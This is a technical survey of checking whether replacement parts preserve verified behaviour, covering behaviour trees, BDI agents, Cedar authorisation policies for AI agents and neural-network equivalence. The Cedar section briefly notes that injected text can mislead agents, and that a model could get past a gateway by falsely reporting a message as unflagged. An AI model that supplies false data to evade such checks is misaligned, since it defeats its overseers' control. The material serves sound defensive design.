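The tree (approved → send) ? hold controls the email agent. If the message is approved, the agent tries to send it. If it isn't approved or sending fails, the agent holds it. The agent frequently re-evaluates the tree from the beginning, so it reacts as soon as an approval arrives or is withdrawn.

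*On modularity in reactive control architectures, with an application to formal verification* (Biggar, Zamani and Shames, 2022) translates behaviour trees, teleo-reactive programs and decision trees into a common form, the decision structure. This is a graph without cycles that has a single starting node, the source. Each node is labelled with an action and each arrow with a return value, and no two arrows from the same node have the same value. To choose an action, the controller starts at the source and looks up what the action there returns in the current state. If an arrow from that node has that value, the controller follows it and repeats the step at the next node. Otherwise, it selects the current node's action. Conditions are treated as actions that only return a value.

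The email tree becomes a decision structure with three nodes. A Success arrow leads from `approved` to `send`, and Failure arrows lead from both `approved` and `send` to `hold`. While `send` returns Running, no arrow matches, so the controller selects `send`.

Biggar and colleagues assume that choosing an action takes negligible time compared with changes in the world. This leaves out deadlines, which one answer set program can meet and an equivalent one can miss.

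### Replacing part of a decision structure

In a decision structure, Biggar and colleagues define a module as a set of nodes that forms a decision structure itself and meets two conditions:

1. All arrows into the set lead to its source.
2. If an arrow with the value r leads from the set to an outside node v, every node in the set has an arrow for r, which leads either to v or to another node in the set.

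A module is like a function call, which has one entry point and returns to the same place whichever line inside it produced the result. In the email structure, `approved` and `send` form a module, because control enters at `approved` and a Failure from either node leads to `hold`. In a behaviour tree, the modules are exactly the subtrees. An algorithm finds all modules of a structure with n nodes and k return values in time proportional to n²k.

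Contracting a module replaces it with a single node, which performs whichever action the module would select and returns that action's value. Biggar and colleagues prove that contraction never changes the controller's behaviour. Control always enters a module at its source, so the contracted node makes the same selection as the module. The returned value then determines where control goes next, regardless of which node in the module produced it.

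Their main theorem turns any test for replacing a single action into a test for replacing a module. Suppose a maintainer has verified a controller against a specification and knows a condition under which replacing one action preserves that result. The maintainer can then replace a module in three steps:

1. Contract the old module to a single action, which leaves the behaviour unchanged.
2. Replace this action with the one obtained by contracting the new module, after checking the condition for these two actions.
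3. Expand the node into the new module, which again leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Conversely, every node is a module, so a test for modules also works for actions. The theorem covers any verification method that always gives the same result for controllers with the same behaviour. This excludes a method that rejects every structure with more than ten nodes, since it could accept the contracted version of a controller and reject the expanded one.

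Biggar and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which describes sequences of states. The formula ○p means that p holds in the next state, ◇p that it holds eventually, and □p that it always holds. A formula models an action if it is true of every sequence of states that can follow when the controller selects the action. For example, ○landed is part of the model of an action that lands a drone.

An action β may then replace an action α at a node if

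- in every state of the world, β returns each value that an arrow from the node carries exactly when α does, and
- the model of β implies the model of α.

The return values agree, so the controller selects every other action under the same conditions as before. The new model implies the old one, so β guarantees everything α guaranteed. The condition is local, since it involves only the two actions and the values that matter at the node. It also doesn't depend on the specification, so a replacement that passes preserves every specification the controller has been shown to meet with these models. Biggar and colleagues suggest that developers could use the condition to build libraries of interchangeable parts.

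### A swap in the drone controller

The main example is a drone with solar panels that waits for a goal location, flies there and takes a photograph. The specification requires the drone to be on the ground whenever its battery is empty, to be on the ground or at high altitude during a storm, and to take the photograph eventually. The model of the world includes the assumptions that storms follow windy weather and that calm, bright conditions eventually become permanent.

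The first design checked the weather before the battery, and the LTL tool Spot found a run in which it fails. In that run, the weather is windy and the battery is low, so the controller selects Avoid, an action that keeps the drone safe by landing or climbing. The drone climbs, and its battery runs out in the air. Checking the battery first led to a different failure, in which the drone landed with a low battery and never took off again. Adding another action that makes the drone ascend fixed this, and Spot confirmed that the resulting controller meets the specification.

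The models that Biggar and colleagues give for the actions are simple enough to check a swap by hand. Suppose a maintainer wants to replace Avoid with Land:

| | Avoid | Land |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | if it is windy or stormy now, the drone is landed or high in the next state | the drone is landed in the next state |
| Location | the drone stays at the goal, or away from it | the same |
| Return values | none that an arrow uses | none that an arrow uses |

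The return values agree. Land's model also implies Avoid's, because a drone that is landed in the next state is landed or high, whatever the weather. We can therefore replace Avoid with Land without running Spot again, and the controller will still meet its specification.

The reverse swap fails the test because the model of Avoid allows the drone to stay in the air, which the model of Land excludes. This difference made the first design fail when the battery was low.

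Biggar and colleagues apply the same condition to a seven-node module that checks the battery, weather and light and can select Land or Avoid. They compare only this module with its replacement, leaving out the nodes that fly to the goal and take the photograph. After a further swap, the controller is equivalent to a behaviour tree with three return values besides Running, whereas the original controller had no equivalent tree of this kind. Swaps can therefore make a controller easier to read while preserving its verified properties.

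Neither kind of swap has to preserve exact behaviour. The old drone could climb above the wind, whereas the one with Land always comes down. In the terms used for traces, the new action is a refinement of the old one with the same return values. That is enough if the specification contains everything people need from the drone. If a ground crew relies on the drone to stay in the air in windy weather, the swap will disrupt their work, because the specification omits that requirement. They can add the requirement or demand a stricter comparison.

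A stricter comparison requires the two models to imply each other, and each to describe its action completely, allowing only sequences that can really follow it. The two actions then permit the same sequences of states. This comparison can still miss the difference between the late and early email agents, because linear temporal logic describes single runs and not the options available during them.

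The local condition can also reject harmless changes. A new module may offer weaker guarantees than the old one even though the whole controller still meets its specification. The maintainer then has to verify a larger part of the controller, and how large depends on where the changes are. In the drone controller, the actions for flying to the goal and ascending form their own module, so changing both affects only two nodes. Changing the actions for flying to the goal and taking the photograph involves a module of five nodes. All of these checks assume that the models are accurate. If the real landing routine sometimes fails in strong wind, the proof that Land can replace Avoid no longer applies to the drone.

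### Checking an agent's choices against its beliefs

Behaviour trees work well for quick reactions. For longer-term goals, many developers use belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. Their beliefs may be incomplete or wrong, their desires are long-term goals, and their intentions are the goals they are currently pursuing. Such an agent has a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition on its beliefs and a list of steps. In the language GWENDOLEN, a plan for a search robot looks roughly like this:

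```
+!leave : { B at(X,Y), B human(X,Y) } ← +found
```

When the robot has the goal of leaving the area and believes a human is in its square, it adds the belief `found`.

*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2018) verifies the choices such agents make given their beliefs. It argues that nobody can prove that a robot will never cause harm in the real world, because the proof would need a complete model of that world. It therefore checks □B¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening", instead of □¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens". The aim is to show that the agent never deliberately chooses something it believes to be unsafe.

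The model checker AJPF runs the agent's actual program. Whenever the agent requests sensor information, AJPF tries every combination of inputs that the developers have listed, without needing estimates of how likely each one is. In the cruise control example, these include a driver braking and accelerating at once.

Dennis and colleagues showed that if the search robot, on a grid of nine squares, never believes it sees a human, it eventually believes it has visited every square. This result concerns only the robot's beliefs. To prove that the robot actually finds the human, they also assume that its sensors are accurate, its motors work, and the human stays in one place. Without the last assumption, the proof fails because the two might keep missing each other.

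The larger example is a group of satellites that fly in formation and can switch fuel lines if one breaks. The table shows the size of some of the checks and how long they took on a dual-core laptop.

| What the agent eventually believes | Assumptions and inputs | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| it is holding its position | planning and manoeuvres succeed; no thruster fails | 33 | 10 s |
| it is holding its position | as above, but one thruster may fail and repairs succeed | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
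| it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | planning succeeds; any of three thrusters may fail | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| all four satellites are in line (leader) | every satellite reports back | 1,381 | 18 min 6 s |
| the satellites have changed from a square to a line (leader) | every satellite reports back | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

A current computer would be faster, but the number of states would still grow. Allowing three thrusters to fail multiplied it by about 500. Dennis and colleagues had to limit the inputs in most experiments and call the technique "very *slow*". It was still useful, because the model checker found situations that the satellite code didn't handle even though the developers had already tested it. One was a repaired thruster that breaks again. The developers added plans for these situations.

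The guarantees this method gives depend on which part is replaced. A new plan changes the agent's program, so the maintainer has to run the model checker again. If the check succeeds, the agent still has the listed properties, but it may otherwise behave differently. Replacing a component outside the agent can take less work. The satellite proof assumes that whenever the agent asks for a route, it eventually believes it has one. A new route planner that meets this assumption and supplies no new kinds of input can replace the old one without running the model checker again. In the cruise control example, the model checker showed that the agent accelerates only when it believes the distance to the car in front is safe. That result still holds with a new sensor, but the passengers' safety also depends on whether the new sensor's readings are correct.

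Rakib and Faruqui use a similar division to make checks smaller. They replace some of the agents in a system with temporal-logic formulas that describe only those agents' external behaviour.

Developers still use AJPF in this way. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends BDI agents partly because AJPF can check their operational code in advance, without slowing the agent down. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) uses testing, which is less demanding, and maps the events in an agent's life cycle onto a simulation.

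### Replacing a step that no longer works

A robot may have to replace part of its own program when a component breaks or a route becomes blocked. *Plan Library Reconfigurability in BDI Agents* (Cardoso, Dennis and Fisher) describes how a GWENDOLEN agent can do this. The agent's capabilities are actions with explicit preconditions and postconditions. For a Mars rover, the capability `move(X1, X2)` requires the rover to be at X1 and leaves it at X2.

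Plans have preconditions and postconditions too. Cardoso and colleagues call a plan valid if each capability's precondition holds when that capability is due to run. They call a replacement rational if the new list of steps is valid, can start whenever the plan's preconditions hold, and achieves the plan's postconditions. These definitions assume that only the plan changes the world while it runs.

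When a capability fails, the agent takes each plan that contains it and works out what will be true just before the failed step. It then uses a standard planning program to find a sequence of the remaining capabilities that leads from that state to the plan's postconditions, and replaces the failed step with that sequence. If the program finds none, the agent cannot replace the capability in that plan.

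In the experiment, the direct route from waypoint 1 to waypoint 2 became unusable, and the planner found a detour through waypoint 3. This repaired all three of the rover's missions. One of them starts at waypoint 3 and originally reached waypoint 2 through waypoint 1. After the repair, the rover drives from 3 to 1, back to 3 and then to 2. Cardoso and colleagues point out that the detour makes sense if the rover is already at waypoint 1 when the failure occurs, but is wasteful if the mission starts afresh.

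The published algorithm also seems to need a check that the complete new plan is valid. The algorithm gives the planner the postconditions of the whole plan as its goal, but the agent still has to carry out the steps after the failed one. Suppose a mission goes from waypoint 1 to 2, collects soil and ends at 5, and its postconditions mention only the final position. If the move to 2 fails, the planner could return the available route from 1 through 4 to 5. The rover would then collect soil at the wrong place and try to leave waypoint 2 without being there. The validity check would catch the impossible move, but the postconditions would have to specify the right soil to ensure that the rover collects it.

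Even a rational replacement preserves only the conditions at the start and end of a plan. If the rover must stay away from waypoint 3, the detour breaks that rule even though the plan still achieves its postconditions. Cardoso and colleagues therefore propose that the agent change its plans during an offline period, such as the Martian night, and that a program model checker verify the relevant properties again before the rover continues. GWENDOLEN's link to AJPF makes this possible in principle, but their experiment covers only the replacement. For plans that need more than a substitute step, *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) uses a logic of what agents can bring about, alone or together.

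## How are the authorisation rules around an AI agent compared before a change?

Developers can enforce a rule such as "stay away from waypoint 3" outside the agent, with a separate program that checks each action before it happens. This suits agents built on language models, because the model only proposes tool calls, such as sending an email or paying a refund, and other software carries them out. In *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, AWS advises developers to treat the model as untrusted, since malicious text in a user's message or a tool's response can mislead it.

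Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform for running agents, has a gateway that checks every tool call passing through it against a set of policies. AWS announced a preview of this feature in December 2025 (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now includes Policy (preview), Evaluations (preview) and more*) and its general release in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). The policies are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed to be easy to analyse automatically. A maintainer who rewrites Cedar policies can use a tool to check whether the new set decides every request the same way as the old one. This comparison often takes a fraction of a second, so authorisation may be the area where equivalence checking is closest to routine use.

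### Permits and forbids

A Cedar request names a principal (the user or program asking), an action and a resource (what the action affects). Its context holds other data, such as the arguments of a tool call. A separate store holds the attributes and group memberships of users and resources.

Each Cedar policy either permits or forbids the requests that meet its conditions. Cedar allows a request only if at least one permit policy applies to it and no forbid policy does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024).

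Set A permits clerks to send messages and forbids everyone to send flagged ones:

```
permit(principal in Role::"clerk", action == Action::"send", resource);
forbid(principal, action == Action::"send", resource)
  when { resource.flagged };
```

Set B has a single policy, which permits clerks to send unflagged messages:

```
permit(principal in Role::"clerk", action == Action::"send", resource)
  unless { resource.flagged };
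```

The two sets decide every request alike. Then a colleague adds a policy that permits managers to send messages. The table assumes that nobody is both a clerk and a manager.

| Request | A | B | A with the managers' policy | B with the managers' policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a clerk sends an unflagged message | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| a clerk sends a flagged message | deny | deny | deny | deny |
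| a manager sends an unflagged message | deny | deny | allow | allow |
| a manager sends a flagged message | deny | deny | deny | allow |

Like the email modules M1 and M2, the two sets agree on their own but disagree once the same addition is made to both. Cedar is also non-monotonic, because adding a forbid policy can withdraw a permission. But a Cedar policy depends only on the request and the store, never on the result of another policy, so loops like the one through `send` and `flagged` can't arise, and every request has exactly one decision.

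### The condition for every context

This independence makes Cedar's counterpart of strong equivalence easy to derive. For a policy set S and a given request, let P(S) mean that some permit policy in S applies, and F(S) that some forbid policy in S applies. S allows the request exactly when P(S) ∧ ¬F(S). If the context adds a set R of further policies, the combined set allows the request exactly when

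(P(S) ∨ P(R)) ∧ ¬F(S) ∧ ¬F(R).

A and B are interchangeable in every context exactly when two conditions hold for every request:

1. F(A) and F(B) have the same truth value.
2. If both are false, P(A) and P(B) have the same truth value.

These conditions are sufficient. If F(A) and F(B) are both true, both combined sets deny the request. If F(A) and F(B) are both false, P(A) and P(B) are equal, so every part of the formula has the same value for A as for B.

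Two choices of the context R show that the conditions are also necessary. If R contains only `permit(principal, action, resource);`, which applies to every request, then A combined with R allows a request exactly when F(A) is false, and B combined with R allows it exactly when F(B) is false. The combined sets therefore agree on every request only if F(A) = F(B), which is the first condition. If R is empty, P(A) ∧ ¬F(A) must equal P(B) ∧ ¬F(B), so P(A) = P(B) wherever the forbids are false, which is the second condition.

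The clerk example violates the first condition, because F(A) is true when anyone sends a flagged message and F(B) is never true. If set B also contained A's forbid policy, the two sets would be interchangeable in every context.

A maintainer can therefore cover every context with two comparisons, one of the original sets and one with the universal permit added to both. The first comparison is enough if neither set contains a forbid policy, or if colleagues will add only forbid policies, which remove the same requests from both sets. The comparisons don't cover deletions. If someone deletes the forbid policy from A, clerks can send flagged mail, but B has no such policy to delete.

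The example also ignores evaluation errors. Cedar skips a policy if evaluating it causes an error, as Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) note in *How We Built Cedar*. If a message has no `flagged` attribute, Cedar skips A's forbid policy, so a clerk can send the message. Under B, Cedar skips the permit policy and denies the request. Cedar's validator guards against this by checking policies against a schema, which lists the attributes each kind of entity has. If `flagged` is optional in the schema, the validator rejects both policy sets until their author adds a check that the attribute is present. If `flagged` is required, the application must supply it for every message.

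### Searching for a request that separates two sets

Cutler and colleagues turn the comparison into a query for an SMT solver, which works like a SAT solver but also handles numbers, strings and sets. For each combination of action, principal type and resource type that the schema allows, their method

1. treats the principal, the resource, the context and the contents of the store as unknowns,
2. translates each policy into a formula, so that `principal in Role::"clerk"` becomes "the clerk role is among the principal's groups",
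3. combines these formulas into "some permit applies and no forbid does" for each policy set, and
4. asks the solver for values that make one set allow the request and the other deny it.

With the managers' policy added, the formulas for sending a message amount to the following:

- A: (clerk ∨ manager) ∧ ¬flagged
- B: (clerk ∧ ¬flagged) ∨ manager

The solver finds that the two formulas differ when clerk is false and manager and flagged are true. The analyser turns this assignment into a concrete request from a manager, together with a store that contains the manager's role and a flagged message. Without the managers' policy, both formulas reduce to clerk ∧ ¬flagged, and the solver finds no assignment for which they differ.

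*Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes the open-source analyser that AWS released in June 2025. The analyser classifies the new set of rules as equivalent to the old one, more permissive, less permissive or incomparable, meaning that each set allows a request the other denies. Two searches are enough to distinguish these results, one for a request that only the old set allows and one for a request that only the new set allows.

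In AWS's example, a photo-sharing service lets people view their own photos and any PNG or JPEG file that isn't private. A developer splits this policy into two permits and a forbid for private files. The analyser reports that the new version is less permissive, because the forbid also stops owners from viewing their own private photos. When the developer moves the privacy exception into the permit for image files, the analyser reports that the versions are equivalent. Neither version then contains a forbid, so they are also interchangeable in every context.

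A change can also loosen a policy while appearing to tighten it. AWS shows a policy for an agent that grants bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 items, unless they include limited-edition products. An update adds "and the quantity exceeds 200" to the exception. This narrows the exception, so an order of 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analyser reports that the discount rules have become more permissive and that the refund rules in the same policy set have not changed.

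Boundary values are also easy to miss. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the example policy tests `amount < 500`, so it denies a refund of exactly $500. Comparing this policy with one that tests `amount <= 500` would produce that request as the counterexample.

Comparing policies becomes more useful when language models write them. AgentCore can generate Cedar policies from a plain-language description, and *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) does the same from an agent's instructions and tool definitions. But *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025) found that models can explain policies consistently and still fail to reconstruct equivalent ones, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence that a rewrite is safe. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon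 LLM Agents* (2026) describes Progent, a system in which a language model drafts and updates the rules. An SMT solver detects updates that expand the agent's privileges, and these updates need approval.

### What the analyser's answer guarantees

The analysis is sound if, whenever the analyser reports that two sets of rules are equivalent, they agree on every request and store that fits the schema. It is complete if every difference it reports is real. Cutler and colleagues proved both properties on paper. They also restricted the translation to a decidable part of logic, so the solver can in principle always reach an answer. This is a clear advantage over ANTHEM, whose searches can end without a result.

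Cedar's designers gave up expressive power to make policies easier to analyse. Rego, a competing policy language, lets policy writers decide how rules combine and which ones take precedence, but Cutler and colleagues expect that an analyser for it would be difficult to build.

Cedar doesn't allow cycles in group membership, but without a constraint the solver might put team A in team B and team B in team A, and report a difference that could never occur. A general axiom against such cycles would make the problem undecidable, so the translation rules them out only among the entities that the policies can inspect.

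The solver can still produce a cycle elsewhere, and its solution describes infinitely many entities. *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) solves both problems with a method for extracting counterexamples. The method keeps the group memberships of the entities that the policies inspect, deletes those of all other entities, and reduces the result to a finite store. The deletions can't change any decision because the policies never use the deleted memberships.

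Torlak proved in Lean that the extraction, the translation and five analyses built on them, including equivalence, are correct. The proofs are about 21,700 lines long, and the executable model is about 2,200. The proofs assume that every entity mentioned in the policies, the request or the store has an entry in the store, and that the SMT solver is correct. A report that two policy sets are equivalent is therefore a certificate only if someone can check the solver's reasoning separately.

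### How long the comparison takes

Cutler and colleagues timed the comparison of policies before and after a refactoring in three example applications. The refactoring splits each policy that covers a list of actions into one policy per action. This is safe unless the schema defines another action as a child of one on the list, because the old policy covers the child and the new ones don't. The median times for translating and solving added up to between 45 and 120 milliseconds for the safe version, depending on the application, and between 55 and 134 milliseconds for a version with such a child action.

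Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight example applications with between 2 and 15 policies each. It made up to 448 queries per application, checking for equivalent policies, policies that imply others, and policies that always allow or always deny. The median query took less than 20 milliseconds to generate and less than 40 to solve, and no application took more than seven seconds in total. The tool found possible mistakes in three of the applications.

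All these examples are small, and Cedar's developers published the eight applications themselves. The comparison may take much longer for an organisation with thousands of interacting policies, because decidability only guarantees that it will eventually produce an answer.

There is better evidence that the analyses are in regular use, since AWS runs a version of Torlak's analyses in production. An older tool, Zelkova, checks who can access AWS resources, and AWS invokes it a billion times a day. Zelkova handles a simpler policy language, and its translation is sound but not complete. AgentCore runs some analyses automatically and does not attach a policy set if it finds certain logical errors, such as conflicting policies. AWS offers the comparison of old and new policy sets as a command-line tool, so maintainers have to run it themselves.

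### Testing the program against its model

The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean, but the deployed program is written in Rust. Disselkoen and colleagues use differential random testing to check that the two match. They generate millions of policies, stores and requests, run both versions on them and compare the outputs. They run these tests daily, for six hours per property.

The method exposed ten bugs, six through differences between the two versions of the authoriser and four between the two versions of the validator. Some were in the model, which, for example, rejected the valid internet address `::`. Another arose because the two versions measured the length of a string differently. The designers eventually removed the string-length feature because they concluded that it would confuse users. Random tests of the Rust program alone found 11 more bugs, mostly in its parser,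 and work on the Lean proofs uncovered another four.

The tests also missed bugs. The Rust program once implemented the `in` operator incorrectly, and no random input triggered the error. Policies use this operator to test group membership, so such a bug could affect a rule as simple as "clerks may send". In one typical run, 35.5 per cent of the generated conditions were only "true" or "false", which test very little of the program. A new generator reduced this to 9.7 per cent.

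AWS also tests its production analyser against Torlak's Lean version every day. The extensive testing is good evidence that the program agrees with the proof, but does not guarantee it.

### Histories, attributes and permitted actions

A comparison of Cedar policies covers one request at a time. A policy that limits each refund to less than $500 doesn't stop an agent from paying $2,000 in five refunds of $400. The application can add a running total to each request's context, but the comparison then depends on that total being correct.

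*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for rules that depend on what the agent has already done, so comparing two versions of a rule requires comparing the sequences of actions they allow. In one case, the application Dyad raised a quota of free messages from five to ten. The old rule allowed 63 sequences built from two kinds of chat, and the new rule allows 2,047, including all 63. In another case, a change meant to loosen a policy raised the number of permitted sequences of at most two steps from 11 to 15 but removed one of the original 11, so anyone whose workflow used that sequence would face a new restriction.

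Two equivalent policy sets also make the same decision only if they receive the same data. In the discount example, the customer's tier comes from a login token, which the language model can't alter, but the quantity and product types come from the model's tool call. If the email agent's gateway also read `flagged` from the tool call, the model could get a flagged message through under either set A or set B by passing "false".

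Other components can also change the data that the policies evaluate. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes custom code that adds to a request's context before Cedar evaluates it. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows policies that apply a threshold to a score between 0 and 1 from a separate content check. A new version of the custom code or the content check can change decisions even if the policies stay the same.

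Even within its permissions, the agent can send an unflagged message to the wrong person or refund $400 to a customer who is owed nothing. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that established principles, such as granting as little access as possible, must now account for decisions the agent itself makes.

An equivalent policy set may even change those decisions. AgentCore hides a tool from the model if it can tell in advance that Cedar would always deny calls to it. It checks this by partial evaluation, which simplifies the policies using the data already known. Suppose the old set has no permit for a tool, and the new set has one with a contradictory condition, such as an amount both below 10 and above 20. Both sets deny every call to the tool, but if partial evaluation misses the contradiction, AgentCore shows the model the tool only under the new set. The model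 may then waste steps calling it.

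## Can two neural networks be proved interchangeable inside a rule-based agent?

Replacing a content check can change the decisions of policies that apply a threshold to its score, and the same is true for rules inside an agent. Suppose a neural network gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the email agent adds the fact `flagged` if the score exceeds 0.5. The rule `send ← not flagged` then determines whether the message goes out. A maintainer wants to replace the network with a faster, compressed copy without changing any rules.

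The network's behaviour comes from training rather than written rules, but the agent's rules receive only facts from it. If both networks produce the same facts for an input, the agent reasons with the same program and gets the same answer sets, whatever rules it contains. The maintainer therefore has to compare only the networks and the step that turns their outputs into facts.

### Three ways for networks to agree

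Let f be the old network, g the new one and X a region of inputs.

- Exact equivalence: f and g have identical outputs for every input in X.
- ε-equivalence: for every input in X, each output of g differs from the corresponding output of f by at most ε.
- Top-1 equivalence: for every input in X, f and g rank the same output highest.

In *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) recommend ε-equivalence for networks that estimate quantities and top-1 equivalence for those that choose a class. Neither implies the other. If the scores for two classes change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top class changes even though each score moves by only 0.02. If they change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, the top class stays the same even though each score moves by 0.3.

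The kind of equivalence a rule engine needs depends on how the agent produces its facts. If the fact is the name of the highest-ranked class, top-1 equivalence is exactly what is needed. If the fact depends on a threshold, such as 0.5, both networks' scores must fall on the same side of it. This is also top-1 equivalence if each network is given a second output fixed at the threshold, because the fact then depends on which output ranks first. Exact equivalence, which compressed networks almost never achieve, is necessary only if the rules use the score itself, for instance by adding up the scores of several messages.

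### Scores near the threshold

Most of the research concerns ε-equivalence, which means that the two networks' outputs differ by at most ε. This doesn't guarantee that both outputs fall on the same side of a threshold. Suppose the agent flags messages that score above 0.5, and ε = 0.1. A message that used to score 0.53 may now score 0.48, so the fact `flagged` disappears, `not flagged` holds, and the agent sends the message. Any message with an old score between 0.4 and 0.6 could cross the threshold in this way.

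If a drop of 0.05 in one score removes a fact, it can disable the whole agent, not just reverse one decision. Suppose the agent contains the record-keeping rule `flagged ← send` as well as `send ← not flagged`. With the fact `flagged`, these two rules have the answer set {flagged}, and the message isn't sent. Without that fact, they have no answer set, because sending the message would flag it and so remove the reason for sending it.

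A smaller ε narrows the band of risky scores, but some risk remains unless a further proof shows that no input in X has an old score inside the band. The error bounds also add up over successive replacements. After two replacements, each with ε = 0.1, the guarantee is only ε = 0.2, which puts old scores between 0.3 and 0.7 at risk. Proofs of modular equivalence can be chained without this loss.

The same reasoning applies to classification. By a lemma in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026), if no output changes by more than ε, the top class's lead over the runner-up changes by at most 2ε, because the top score can fall by ε while the runner-up's rises by ε. A class that leads by more than 2ε therefore remains the top class.

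The agent can still turn an ε-bound into an exact guarantee at run time. If the new score is above 0.6, the old score is above 0.5, and if the new score is at most 0.4, the old score is at most 0.5, so in both cases the two networks give the same fact. If the agent runs the old network on the remaining messages, its facts are exactly what they were before the replacement, as long as every message lies in X. The time saved depends on how many messages score between 0.4 and 0.6.

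### Tracking the difference

To prove an ε-bound, a tool has to cover all inputs in X at once. The networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's values by weights, sums the results and adds a constant. It then usually applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with zero.

The obvious method bounds each network's output separately and subtracts the bounds. Suppose the old network is max(0, x), the new one is max(0, 0.9x), and x lies between 0 and 1. The old output ranges over [0, 1] and the new one over [0, 0.9], so the difference lies in [0 − 0.9, 1 − 0] = [−0.9, 1]. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because its extremes combine x = 0 in one network with x = 1 in the other, although both always receive the same x.

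Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, go through both networks together and bound the difference at every neuron. This is differential verification. In the example, it takes two steps:

1. Before ReLU, the difference is x − 0.9x = 0.1x, which lies in [0, 0.1].
2. Neither x nor 0.9x is negative on this region, so ReLU changes nothing and the difference stays in [0, 0.1].

In the next layer, suppose the old network multiplies its value a by a weight w, and the new one multiplies its value b by v. The new difference is

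wa − vb = w(a − b) + (w − v)b.

The first term carries the earlier difference forward, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. With w = 2 and v = 1.9, the bound becomes 2 · [0, 0.1] + 0.1 · [0, 0.9] = [0, 0.29], which is the exact range. Separate bounds would give [−1.71, 2]. If w − v is small, the difference grows slowly from layer to layer.

The bound can be too wide when ReLU's input can have either sign. If x lies in [−1, 1], the difference before ReLU lies in [−0.1, 0.1]. ReLU never moves two numbers further apart or reverses their order, so the same bound holds afterwards, but the true range is [0, 0.1]. Splitting the region at zero gives the true range, because both outputs are 0 for negative x and the earlier calculation applies for positive x. ReluDiff keeps splitting the region and testing sample inputs until it finds a proof or a counterexample or runs out of time.

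Paulsen and colleagues also tested whether tools built for single networks could prove that a network equals a copy of itself. ReluVal ran for several hours without an answer, and DeepPoly cannot prove it however long it runs. ReluDiff proved it in less than a second. It also proved 745 of 842 properties of small networks, while no other tool proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) later approximated the difference between networks more tightly.

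Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, replaced intervals with zonotopes in a tool called VeryDiff. A zonotope describes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared variables between −1 and 1. For x in [0, 1], x = 0.5 + 0.5e and 0.9x = 0.45 + 0.45e. Both values depend on the same x, so they share the variable e, and subtracting them gives 0.05 + 0.05e, which again lies in [0, 0.1].

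Shared variables alone are not enough in larger networks, because every ReLU whose input can be positive or negative adds a new variable for its approximation error, and the new variables of the two networks don't cancel. VeryDiff therefore computes a third zonotope for the difference between the networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the benefit with two copies of one small network, for which the third zonotope gives a difference of exactly [0, 0].

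### Complexity and experiments

Each ReLU neuron is either on or off, so n neurons can divide the inputs into up to 2ⁿ pieces, each with its own formula. Teuber, Kleine Büning and their colleagues showed in 2021 that deciding ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and the VeryDiff paper proves the same for top-1 equivalence. So, as with strong equivalence of rules without variables, short evidence can show that a replacement fails, here an input on which the networks disagree.

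The first tools could handle only small networks. MILPEquiv, by Kleine Büning and colleagues, turns both networks and the equivalence property to be checked into one optimisation problem. The 2021 paper introduced NNEquiv, which passes whole sets of inputs through one network and then the other. With ε = 0.05, NNEquiv took between 85 and 327 seconds to compare each of four pairs of networks from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system with five inputs. MILPEquiv hit the three-hour time limit on three of these pairs. It was faster than NNEquiv on four of five pairs that classify 64-pixel images of digits.

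The table shows how VeryDiff did on larger sets of questions, each about one pair of networks and one input region. VeryDiff had two minutes per question on a single processor core. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, here with 784 pixels each.

| Networks | Change | ε | Questions | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, hidden layers of 50 neurons | 5–30% of neurons removed | 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 153 | 1% |
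| MNIST, two hidden layers of 100 neurons | 5% of neurons removed | 1 | 701 | 352 | 62 | 41% |
| MNIST, two or three hidden layers of 100 to 1,024 neurons | 21% or 51% of weights removed, then more training | 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 310 | 75% |

The strongest general-purpose verifier in the comparison, α,β-CROWN, proved 121 of the ACAS Xu questions and 175 in the second row. It found more counterexamples than VeryDiff in the second row (110 versus 62), so a maintainer who suspects a difference would benefit from running both. Without the third zonotope, VeryDiff proved only 23 of the 352.

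These results are good for the method but less reassuring about compression. Half of the ACAS Xu replacements broke the bound, and the MNIST bound is loose. If a logistic function turns a raw output into a score between 0 and 1, a shift of 1 in the raw output can move the score from 0.5 to 0.73.

### Pruning and retraining

Pruning removes neurons or weights and leaves the remaining weights unchanged, so the difference between the two networks' weights, w − v, is zero for most connections. Further training changes nearly all the weights, so each layer adds a new difference, and later layers multiply the differences from earlier ones.

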